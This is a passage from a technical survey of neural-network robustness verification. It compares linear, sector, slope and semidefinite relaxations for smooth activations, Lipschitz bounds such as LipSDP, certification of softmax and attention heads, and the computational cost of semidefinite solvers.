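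The gain over α-CROWN was small. On random networks with four layers of 50 to 1,000 sigmoid neurons, all with weights drawn from the same distribution, α-sig's bounds were 0.1% to 1.3% tighter. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation, because α-sig started from interval arithmetic while α-CROWN computed better pre-activation bounds. That extra work probably explains part of why α-sig was 8 to 360 times faster.

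Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, extend the idea to almost any activation f. Their method, SLiR, takes any slope m and shifts the line up until it clears the curve:

b(m) = the maximum of f(y) − my over [l, u].

The line my + b(m) is then a valid upper bound for any slope m, so an optimiser can vary m without losing soundness. For the sigmoid, tanh and ELU (a smoothed ReLU), the maximum occurs at an end point or where f′(y) = m, which has a closed-form solution. For other functions, SLiR encloses the curve once between piecewise linear functions and uses those to calculate how far to shift the line. SLiR takes the range of slopes from the smallest convex set containing the curve, because for any slope outside that range, another line gives a tighter bound everywhere inside the interval.

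SLiR and α-CROWN each verified 33 of 100 MNIST images for a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons at ε = 8/255. For a tanh network of the same size, SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN, the older tool, verified 20. So α-CROWN's lines for S-shaped functions leave little to gain, and a curved set could not improve on the best lines for a single neuron anyway.

### Sector constraints

Semidefinite verifiers need quadratic constraints, and the sigmoid satisfies no useful quadratic equation like the ReLU's z² = yz. The simplest substitute is a sector constraint, which places the output between two lines that cross at a point on the curve:

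(z − 0.5)(0.5 + y/4 − z) ≥ 0.

The points that satisfy this inequality form two wedges that meet at (0, 0.5). This set is not convex, and the lifted program also allows averages of its points. For y in [−4, 4], these averages fill a parallelogram with corners (−4, −0.5), (−4, 0.5), (4, 1.5) and (4, 0.5). At y = 0, the wedges contain only the output 0.5, but the parallelogram contains every output from 0 to 1.

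Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the sector with the pre-activation bounds. On [−4, 4], the line from (0, 0.5) to any point on the curve has a slope of at least 0.12, so the lower slope can rise from 0 to 0.12. A further quadratic constraint can keep z between σ(−4) and σ(4). Working out the lifted program by hand for one neuron gives these ranges at y = 0:

| Constraints on the neuron | Outputs allowed at y = 0 |
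|---|---|
| Sector with slopes 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Sector with slopes 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| The same sector and limits on z | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Smallest convex set | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Adding more sectors tightens the relaxation further. Fazlyab and colleagues enclose tanh in the intersection of three. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses two sectors for the sigmoid and tanh, which cross the curve at m and −m for a chosen m. Two sectors follow the bend on each side of zero much better than one, but they double the number of inequalities. However many sectors a verifier adds, the lifted set for one neuron is convex and contains the graph, so it can't be smaller than the graph's convex hull, a limit that tangent lines already reach.

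Newton and Papachristodoulou's experiments do not settle how well sectors work in whole networks. Their sigmoid accuracy test used a random network with ten layers of 50 neurons and compared their method only with interval arithmetic. The network's outputs shrank almost to a point, so the test was easy for any method that tracks how neurons depend on one another.

### Slope constraints link neurons

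A sector compares a neuron with a fixed point on the curve. A slope constraint, like the one that DeepSDP uses to link pairs of ReLUs, compares two neurons i and j with the same activation. The sigmoid's slope lies between 0 and 1/4, so the constraint becomes

(z_i − z_j)((y_i − y_j)/4 − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

For example, let one sigmoid neuron receive y and another y + 0.1, with y in [−4, 4]. The second output exceeds the first by at most 0.025. If the verifier encloses each neuron separately in its smallest convex set, the difference can reach about 0.21, because the second output can be at the top of its set while the first is at the bottom. The slope constraint limits the difference to 0.025. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope range as 0 to 1, which is valid but four times as wide as necessary, and would give a limit of 0.1 here.

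In this example, the flat inequality z_j − z_i ≤ 0.025 would work equally well, because the two inputs differ by a constant. The quadratic form is more useful when the difference between the inputs varies and can change sign.

Slope constraints take a lot of computation in large networks because they apply to pairs of neurons, and a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs. Many of these pairs link distant layers, which destroys the sparsity that lets a solver split one large matrix into small ones. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out slope constraints for both reasons.

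### A neuron with several inputs

Flat bounds can also use the separate limits on each input to a neuron. The sets above use only an interval for y = w·x + b. Carrasco and Muñoz compute the smallest convex set containing the graph of σ(w·x + b) when x lies in a box.

One of their examples has w = (10, 5) and b = −10, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner (0, 1), y = −5 and the neuron outputs 0.007. Over the whole box, y ranges from −10 to 5, and the one-dimensional set for that interval allows outputs up to 0.37 at y = −5. The joint set allows only 0.007 at this corner, because a corner of a box is not an average of other points in the box.

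After rescaling the inputs to [0, 1] and making all weights positive, the formula for the upper edge has three cases:

1. If y is at or beyond the touching point t, the edge is the function itself.
2. If y is below t but reaches it when x is scaled up until its largest coordinate equals 1, the edge is the straight line from the value at x = 0.
3. Otherwise, the edge follows from the same problem on the face of the box where the largest coordinate equals 1, which has one input fewer.

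With n inputs, the calculation needs at most n one-dimensional sets. It also gives the slope of the set's edge almost everywhere, which defines a tangent plane that a linear solver can add as a cut. This set still treats each neuron separately, but it is tighter than any in the framework of Salman and colleagues, which relaxes each activation over its interval alone.

### Slope constraints and the Lipschitz constant

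Slope constraints also bound how fast a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs, in the Euclidean norm. Inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, no margin can fall by more than √2·Lε, so a small enough L certifies robustness. The simplest bound on L is the product of the spectral norms ‖W‖ of the layers' weight matrices, assuming no activation has a slope above 1.

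*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) tightens this bound with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. The program compares the network on two inputs and tracks only the differences, written Δ. For a ReLU, each neuron satisfies Δz(Δy − Δz) ≥ 0. Using the S-procedure, the program finds the smallest L² for which non-negative weights on these inequalities, one per neuron, prove ‖Δf‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖².

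The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the gain. Both weight matrices have ‖W‖ = √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. With weight 2 on each neuron's constraint, and with d for the change in x,

d² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² = 2Δz₁(d − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(−d − Δz₂) + (d − Δz₁ + Δz₂)².

Every term on the right is non-negative, so LipSDP proves L = 1. If the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, LipSDP returns 2. Its constraints don't encode that the two inputs are opposites, so they allow both neurons to be on at once.

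The original paper also had a version with constraints between pairs of neurons, which it described as the tightest. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this version is wrong. It assumes that

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δy₁ − Δy₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose two ReLUs receive (0, 1) for one network input and (−1.5, 0) for another. Then Δy = (1.5, 1) and Δz = (0, 1), so the left side of the inequality is −1.5. The slope constraint in the previous subsection compares two points on one curve, while this inequality compares two differences, which involve four points.

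The error can produce false certificates. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its true Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so Δy₁ = Δy₂, and the false inequality forces Δz₁ = Δz₂. The network's output depends on the difference between the two neurons, so the program certifies an arbitrarily small L. The 2019 paper reported that the paired version's bounds almost matched a simple lower bound on L, but this doesn't show that they are tight, because an invalid bound can be too low. The version with one weight per neuron remains valid, and later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses it for this reason.

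Some activations act on groups of values. MaxMin takes a pair and returns the larger and the smaller, and GroupSort sorts larger groups. Neither increases the distance between two inputs, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens et al., 2024) shows that rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives a bound of √2. The paper replaces the slope constraints with constraints based on two facts: sorting a group does not increase the distance between two inputs, and it preserves the group's sum. In the paper's tests, dropping most of the terms that use the sum did not change the bounds.

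### Faster versions of LipSDP

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and hidden neuron, so the program becomes too large for deep networks. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) splits this matrix into smaller ones without changing the bound. Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced ECLipsE in 2024, which solves a small problem at each layer in order. Its faster variant replaces these problems with formulas. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and several newer methods often give tighter bounds than the fast variant.

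These bounds hold for all inputs, so they can be looser than necessary on a small region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead computes a separate slope range for each neuron over a given ball. For a sigmoid neuron whose input stays in [2, 4], the slope lies between 0.018 and 0.105, compared with 0 to 0.25 globally. Computation time still grows linearly with depth. As the ball shrinks, the bounds approach the exact local Lipschitz constant, the norm of the network's derivative at the centre.

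*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even the fast versions scale far worse than multiplying norms. Exact methods are slower still. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several based on integer programming or branch and bound, all of which take exponential time. LipSDP also measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, so a certificate for an ℓ∞ box must cover the much larger ℓ2 ball that contains the box.

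### Squared activations

For the activation z = y², the lifted program has an exact linear equation, because the entry for y² simply equals z. Take two inputs in the unit disc and the margin

m(x) = 1.5 + (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁².

The two neurons receive y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁. The quadratic part expands to −x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², whose matrix has eigenvalues √2 and −√2. The minimum of the quadratic part over the disc is therefore −√2, at x ≈ (0.92, −0.38), and the worst-case margin is about 0.086.

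The semidefinite program finds this value exactly. The proof is the identity

(x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁² + √2 = √2(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (ax₁ + bx₂)²,

with a² = √2 − 1, b² = √2 + 1 and ab = 1. The first term on the right is non-negative on the disc, and the second is a square. The existence of such a proof is no accident. The S-lemma states that when there is only one quadratic constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, the S-procedure loses nothing, even if the objective is not convex.

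A relaxation that treats the neurons separately lets y₂ range over [−1, 1], and the smallest convex set around the parabola there allows z₂ = 1 at every y₂. At x = 0 it therefore allows z₁ = 0 together with z₂ = 1, which lowers the quadratic part to −2 and the margin to −0.5. Curved edges don't help, because the set's lower edge is already the exact parabola. Splitting on the sign of x₁ raises the minimum of the quadratic part to about −1.60 in both halves, which is still too low to prove the margin positive.

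The exactness depends on the input set being a disc and the network having a single squared layer. A box gives one constraint per input, and minimising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, so no semidefinite program of moderate size can always be exact. A second squared layer makes the output a polynomial of degree four, so the S-lemma no longer applies. The lifted program still gives valid bounds.

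Newton and Papachristodoulou's framework can tighten such bounds by replacing the constant weights in the S-procedure with sum-of-squares polynomials. Higher-degree polynomials can give tighter bounds but make the optimization problem larger. On a random ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons, second-degree weights gave nearly exact output bounds, while constant weights only matched DeepSDP. Polynomial activations fit this framework directly, but the paper's experiments cover only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

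### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are the usual activations in large language models. GELU is y·Φ(y), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and SiLU is y·σ(y). Since Φ and σ lie between 0 and 1, both functions satisfy the sector constraint z(y − z) ≥ 0. Unlike ReLU, they dip below zero and are not monotone. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, and SiLU's from about −0.10 to 1.10. The original LipSDP assumes nonnegative slopes, so it covers neither function, but the version by Xu and Sivaranjani allows a negative lower limit on the slope.

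Kern and colleagues directly compare linear bounds on convolutional networks, with ε = 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the number of images verified out of 100. SOL, an earlier tool, computes one near-optimal pair of lines per neuron and does not adjust it to the margin.

| Network | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | SOL | SLiR before tuning slopes | SLiR after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
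| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 70 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| MNIST, SiLU | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 61 | 5 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

SLiR's large lead over α-CROWN on SiLU is weak evidence that tuning the slopes helps. α-CROWN has custom lines for GELU, but it builds its bounds for most other functions from elementary operations, which makes them looser. SOL uses fixed lines and does as well as SLiR. Tuning the slopes adds at most three verified images in any row.

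The gap to the attack upper bound is 10 to 17 images on MNIST and about 40 on CIFAR-10. A tighter set for each neuron is unlikely to close it, since SLiR's lines can already come close to the smallest convex set. The remaining gap must come from the pre-activation bounds, the lack of constraints linking neurons, an imperfect search for slopes or a weak attack. Semidefinite constraints could link the neurons, but Kern and colleagues compare SLiR only with other linear methods, and the semidefinite verifiers described here were tested on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. How much a curved relaxation would gain on a GELU or SiLU network is therefore unknown.

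## Do curved sets help for softmax and attention?

A ReLU or sigmoid neuron applies a fixed curve to one number. An attention head, the main component of the transformer networks behind language models, compares the items of a sequence, called tokens, with one another. To update one token, the head computes a query vector q from it, and a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j from every token j. Each is a linear function of its token. The head then takes three steps:

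1. It scores each token by s_j = q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the vectors.
2. It turns the K scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).
3. It outputs the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K.

Steps 1 and 3 multiply two quantities that both change with the input, and every weight in step 2 depends on all K scores. A verifier therefore has to relax functions of many variables, and a separate interval for each variable doesn't capture how they vary together.

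### The product of two uncertain numbers

Suppose x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y lies in [l_y, u_y], and let w stand for xy. Multiplying the interval constraints in pairs gives four linear inequalities:

w ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y
w ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y
w ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y
w ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

The first, for example, comes from rearranging (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. On the box [−1, 1]², the four inequalities reduce to |x + y| − 1 ≤ w ≤ 1 − |x − y|. The error is largest at the centre, where the true product is 0 and the relaxation allows any value from −1 to 1. For a general box, the largest error is the product of the two half-widths.

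No curved set can be tighter here. If we fix one variable, xy is linear in the other, so every point of the graph is a weighted average of the four corner points. The smallest convex set containing the graph is therefore the tetrahedron with those corners, and the four inequalities describe its faces. Curvature can help when the inputs lie in the unit disc instead, because then xy = (x² + y² − (x − y)²)/2 is at most (1 − (x − y)²)/2, which halves the error at the centre to 0.5.

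Adding up products causes a much larger loss. Let q and k each range over a ball of radius ρ around zero in d dimensions. Their dot product is at most ρ², but relaxing each of the d products separately lets them all reach their maximum at once, which gives a bound of dρ². This is 64 times too large when d = 64. A PSD matrix of all the products gives exactly ρ². It limits the entry for q_h k_h to the square root of the product of the entries for q_h² and k_h², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of these roots to ρ².

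### Choosing the plane with a ReLU

Bound propagation can pass on only one upper and one lower plane per product, although the tetrahedron has two of each. The linear verifier of Shi and others (2020) always used the same upper plane and the same lower plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a ReLU to choose between them. If A and B are the two upper planes, their minimum is A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound α(A − B) gives the upper plane (1 − α)A + αB. On [−1, 1]², for example, α = ½ gives w ≤ 1.

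One version sets each α to 0 or 1 by a rule, and the other tunes all of them by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. Liu and colleagues tested both on sentiment classifiers with eight attention heads, a hidden size of 512, and one, two, three or six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer language model. The input region was an ℓ1 ball around the vector of a single word. With one layer, both versions certified about the same radius as the 2020 verifier. With six layers, the tuned version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 verifier's, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times as large.

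With six layers, tuning raised the average time per task from 11 to 974 seconds on one dataset and from 8 to 673 on the other. These certificates cover whole classifiers, but the input region is narrow. The group notes that a small ball around a word's vector may contain few other words.

### Sets that mix norms with boxes

A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables, each between −1 and 1. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extends it to the multi-norm zonotope, in which a group of noise variables can instead be bounded together by their ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. With an ℓ2 bound, the set is the Minkowski sum of an ellipsoid and a zonotope, so it can describe an ℓ2 perturbation without first enclosing it in a box.

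The average certified radius was 28 times that of the best earlier method. The method also certified classifiers against replacing every word of a long text with a synonym, where checking all combinations would take 100 to 1,000 times longer. The factor of 28 doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the method also has its own rules for softmax and dot products.

### Curved bounds on the softmax

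The first softmax weight equals 1/(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s₁)), where the sum runs over the other tokens. Earlier linear verifiers split this into a sum of exponentials and a reciprocal, and bounded each exponential and the reciprocal with a chord and a tangent. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep the exact curve as a bound wherever this gives a convex constraint. For example, a sum of exponentials is convex, so it can be its own lower bound. They derive a second pair of bounds by writing the weight as e^(−L), where L is the logarithm of the denominator and is also convex.

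With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid of the score difference. Take a difference between −2 and 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the formulas give these ranges:

| Relaxation | Weights allowed at equal scores |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| Curved, from exponentials and a reciprocal | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Curved, from the logarithm | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Smallest convex set | 0.47 to 0.53 |

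Wei and colleagues prove in general that the curved bounds improve on the linear ones. But the sigmoid tangent lines from the previous section match the last row of the table. The curved bounds are looser than these lines because they relax two simpler functions in turn, and the errors accumulate. For more than two tokens, the smallest set has no equally simple formula, and the logarithm-based bounds again did better in the group's numerical tests. Their upper bound had half the average error of the other curved bound, and their lower bound was sometimes three or more times tighter.

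### The exact optimum over a box of scores

At a softmax, bound propagation needs only the minimum of c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K for one known vector c, with each score in its own interval. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this problem exactly.

The objective is a ratio of two sums that are linear in the numbers e^(s_j). The ratio is monotonic in each of these numbers when the others are fixed, so some optimum puts every score at an end of its interval. Raising a score moves the average towards that token's coefficient, so at this optimum the scores with coefficients below the optimal value are at their upper limits, and those with coefficients above it are at their lower limits. After sorting the coefficients, only K + 1 candidates remain.

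For example, let c = (0, 1, 3) and let every score lie in [−1, 1]. Raising the scores of the zero, one, two or three smallest entries of c from −1 to 1 gives softmax-weighted averages of 1.33, 0.43, 0.66 and 1.33, so the minimum is 0.43. No valid lower bound that uses only c and the score intervals can exceed this minimum, whatever the shape of the relaxation set.

With this result, one can measure how much the softmax relaxation loosened the certified bound. On synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens, replacing the curved logarithm bounds with the exact optimum closed 13% to 20% of the gap between the certified bound and the best attack. The rest of the gap comes from other parts of the verifier or from weak attacks. The exact method was also faster, taking 0.08 seconds instead of 2.0 for 128 tokens.

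Compared with CROWN, the gains in verified images were larger:

- **MNIST, zeros against ones.** On a small attention classifier with 16 tokens and an ℓ∞ box of ε = 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier certified rose from 20% to 78%.
- **MNIST, all ten digits.** At ε = 0.02, the same share rose from 3% to 13%.
- **Fashion-MNIST, a full block.** This network adds a small ReLU network after four attention heads of total width 32. At ε = 0.02, verified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, while ordinary accuracy was 70.8%.

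Vertex-Softmax had mixed results against α-CROWN. On four tokens of width 32, Vertex-Softmax certified 50% of cases, α-CROWN certified 25%, and branch and bound with ten minutes per case certified 29%. On a block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41% of cases at ε = 0.03 and Vertex-Softmax certified 34%, but at ε = 0.05 α-CROWN certified only 7% and Vertex-Softmax 16%. All of these networks have a single attention block.

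### Cones for a whole attention head

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, relaxes the three steps of a head together. The program bounds one linear function of the head's output while every token varies in a ball, an ellipsoid or a box. It combines three kinds of cone:

- **Exponential cones.** This cone is the closure of the set of triples (a, b, t) with b > 0 and a ≥ b·e^(t/b). Setting b = 1 gives a ≥ e^t. For each token, a is the attention weight and t is its logarithm, which equals the score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A chord gives the upper limit on a, so the program encloses the exponential in its smallest convex set over the interval for t. The weights must also sum to 1.
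- **One PSD matrix.** Its rows stand for the number 1, the perturbations of all the tokens and the attention weights. It contains the products needed for the scores and for the output.
- **Second-order cones.** These limit the Euclidean length of a vector by a linear expression. Here they require the product of a weight and its token's perturbation to be no longer than the weight times the ball's radius.

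The program also uses each weight's interval to limit the entry for the squared weight, as the ReLU programs do for squared neuron values. Ataei proves that the relaxation gap then shrinks at least as fast as ρ², where ρ is the perturbation radius. In synthetic tests with a weaker limit on the squared weights, the gap shrank only slightly faster than ρ.

Attention is hard to certify because of the dot product between query and key, not because of the softmax. If the query is fixed, the output can exceed a value λ exactly when the sum of e^(s_j)(h_j − λ) over the tokens can be positive, where s_j is token j's attention score and h_j is its value in the direction of interest. Each term depends on one token, so each can be maximised separately, and a search over λ finds the exact worst case in a median of 0.13 seconds. If the query and a key both vary in boxes, their dot product can encode the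 problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges between them as possible, so certification is NP-hard even with two tokens.

The main test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on five short prompts. Each head was certified separately for a query at the fifth position, which attends to five tokens. Each varying token's vector could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's possible range.

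| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Linear program | Conic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The linear program is Ataei's own simpler certificate, which limits the weights and the values separately. The conic program beat CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and by at least a factor of two in 96% of them. CROWN's gap also shrinks roughly like ρ² or faster, so the conic program's advantage at small radii is a smaller constant factor.

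The conic program is much slower. With a varying query, CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN at most 0.7, while the conic program took a median of 22. Its median time rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 for thirteen. The PSD matrix has 966 rows for five tokens, and each further token adds 193.

These certificates cover one head, and do not show that GPT-2's prediction stays the same. Certifying across several layers is difficult even for tiny models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagated sets through a synthetic four-layer transformer of width 32. At ε = 0.01, this certified nothing at the second and third layers after the first. Linearising all the earlier layers in one step recovered these cases, but the method estimates the linearisation error from 30 sampled points, so the result is not a proof for the whole region.

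### Curvature or joint treatment?

The evidence favours bounding attention scores and values jointly. Once the score intervals are fixed, curved sets have little room to improve the softmax bound, because Vertex-Softmax already gives the best possible bound for those intervals. The information the intervals omit matters more. In a small diagnostic problem with one attention row, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi traced 0.157 of the remaining gap of 0.205 to bounding the values separately from the scores.

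Ataei shows why such a bound must be loose. Suppose a token's score rises as its value falls. The separate intervals still allow the highest score together with the highest value, which no input produces. A second token set, in which the score and the value vary independently, has the same intervals and can reach that combination. A bound computed from the intervals has to hold for both sets, so it is loose for the first.

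The GPT-2 results fit this account. With a fixed query, the scores are linear in the tokens, and CROWN's gap was 4 to 5 times the conic program's. When the query also varies, the scores contain products, and the ratio rose to between 8 and 22. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed its median ratio by less than 0.1%.

Ataei also proves a lower bound on the error of any method that relaxes one operation at a time. The result applies when the method bounds what remains of a function after subtracting its linear part. Such a method adds up the separate maxima of all the operations, as in the dot product whose bound was dρ². In 132 tests on blocks of GPT-2, the theory predicted that the median overestimate would be a factor of 140. CROWN's actual overestimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the predictions at the two smaller radii.

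No experiment replaced the exponential cones with tangent lines, or the PSD matrix with flat inequalities over several variables, so the share of the gain due to curvature is unmeasured. The PSD cone links the products through its curved boundary, so it combines curvature with constraints over several variables. But in the dot-product example, the single flat inequality w₁ + … + w_d ≤ ρ² would give the same bound if the verifier could identify and include it.

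## What does solving the semidefinite program cost?

Ataei's program for a single attention head needed a matrix with 966 rows, and general-purpose solvers struggle with anything much larger. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, put the practical limit at about 200 ReLUs for an MNIST network. Researchers have tried to get past this limit by splitting the matrix, by working only with the multipliers, and by storing the matrix as a thin factor.

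### Entries and operations

If a network has n neurons, counting the inputs, the lifted matrix has n + 1 rows and about n²/2 distinct entries. An interior-point solver moves through the inside of the feasible set and usually gets close to the optimum in a few dozen steps. At each step it factorises a matrix with n + 1 rows, which takes about n³/3 multiplications.

The table compares one factorisation with one backward pass of bound propagation for fully connected networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, assuming eight bytes per number.

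| | 10,000 neurons | 65,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct matrix entries | 5 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| Memory for the matrix | 0.4 GB | 17 GB |
| Multiplications, one factorisation | 3 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Multiplications, one backward pass | 9 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10⁷ |

The comparison understates the work in bound propagation, which also needs a backward pass for every hidden neuron to get pre-activation bounds. For the smaller network, these passes take about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in total. But a semidefinite verifier usually needs the same bounds, so its factorisations are extra work. Chiu and colleagues timed α-CROWN at 47 seconds per image on a convolutional network with 65,000 neurons, although its bounds there were very loose.

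Published estimates of how much computation the solver needs differ widely. Chiu and colleagues describe it as cubic in n, while Dathathri and colleagues give n⁶ operations and n⁴ memory. The cubic figure assumes a solver that exploits the structure of the ReLU constraints, of which there are only a few per neuron. A solver that treats every matrix entry as a separate unknown must solve a linear system with n²/2 rows. For 10,000 neurons, storing that system would take about 10 petabytes.

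### Splitting the matrix along the layers

LayerSDP replaces the large matrix with one block per pair of adjacent layers, and the bound stays the same. Newton and Papachristodoulou apply the same idea to the matrix of multipliers, where the entries for neurons two or more layers apart are zero. They draw a graph with a node for each neuron and an edge wherever the matrix may be nonzero. The graph is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that aren't consecutive in the loop. For such a graph, the matrix is PSD exactly when it is a sum of smaller PSD matrices, one for each maximal group of fully connected nodes. In a feed-forward network, each group consists of the neurons in two adjacent layers.

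How much computation is saved by splitting the matrix into blocks, one for each pair of adjacent layers, depends on the network's shape. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, factorising nine blocks of about 2,000 rows takes 14 times fewer operations than factorising one matrix of 10,000 rows. For two layers, splitting saves nothing. Wide convolutional layers also limit the saving. The smaller MNIST network of Dathathri and colleagues has roughly 10,000 activations, nearly all of them in two adjacent convolutional layers, so one block would be almost as large as the full matrix.

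The blocks must also have matching entries for the layers they share. With 1,000 neurons per layer, each overlap adds about 500,000 equations, which an interior-point solver must also handle. First-order solvers avoid the interior-point solver's linear system but often return less accurate solutions.

Newton and Papachristodoulou timed their method on small random networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. With 100 layers, the version without splitting exceeded the limit at just over two neurons per layer, while the split version could handle wider layers. With eight ReLU neurons per layer, DeepSDP was faster on shallow networks and the split version was faster on deeper ones. These networks are far narrower than image classifiers, so the tests cover the case where splitting helps most.

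### A valid bound from an unfinished solution

A verifier does not need the program's optimal matrix, because any admissible multipliers give a valid bound through the S-procedure. Let v be the vector containing 1 and all the neuron values for a real input. For any choice of weights and any number b, the margin can be written as

m(x) = b + (weighted constraints) + v·Sv,

where S is whatever symmetric matrix makes the two sides equal. If S is PSD and the weights on inequalities are non-negative, the margin is at least b.

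A solver that stops early usually returns an S with a slightly negative smallest eigenvalue λ. Then v·Sv is still at least λ‖v‖². If R² is an upper limit on ‖v‖² over all real inputs, Chiu and Zhang get the rigorous bound

m(x) ≥ b + R²·min(0, λ).

In the toy network, the vector is v = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), and ‖v‖² never exceeds 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Suppose a solver stops with weights 0.85 on 1 − x₁² ≥ 0, 0.35 on 1 − x₂² ≥ 0 and −0.7 on each equation z² − yz = 0, and returns b = 0.09. That is too high, since the program's true value is 0.086. The smallest eigenvalue of S is about −0.00087, so the corrected bound is 0.09 − 7 × 0.00087 ≈ 0.084, which still proves that the margin is positive.

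The correction matters because solvers tolerate small violations. Ueda and colleagues found that the commercial solver MOSEK can return matrices that slightly violate the equations, and that its settings allow small negative eigenvalues. The correction lowers the bound more for larger networks. If all 10,000 neuron values lie between −1 and 1, R² can be about 10,000, and an eigenvalue of −0.0001 then lowers the bound by about 1.

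### Searching over multipliers only

Dathathri and colleagues built an algorithm on this correction. They rescale every neuron value to lie between −1 and 1, so R² is n + 1, and maximise the corrected bound over the weights. The only remaining constraint is that some weights must be non-negative, so the algorithm sets any of those that become negative to zero. The algorithm can stop at any time, because the weights at every step give a valid bound once the eigenvalue is known exactly.

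Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue of S and its eigenvector. The Lanczos method finds them approximately by repeatedly multiplying a vector by S, without storing S itself. Multiplying by S mostly consists of multiplying one layer's entries by the next weight matrix, and the later layer's entries by that matrix's transpose. These are the operations of a forward and a backward pass, which GPUs do quickly. Memory grows with n times the number of Lanczos rounds, and about 200 rounds were enough.

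The eigenvector also shows how to improve the weights. It acts as a fake list of neuron values that S does not rule out. A gradient step raises the weight on each constraint the list violates and lowers the weight on the others.

Lanczos can only overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, so its error makes the bound too optimistic. The group therefore used an exact eigenvalue computation for every reported bound. On a CIFAR-10 network, the Lanczos bound was too optimistic by 0.14 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.60 between the certified bound and the attack. The exact computation took 5 minutes, while Lanczos took roughly 0.1 seconds. The exact computation also needs the full matrix, so the search uses little memory but the final check does not. If its running time grows cubically, the final check would take about a day for 65,000 neurons.

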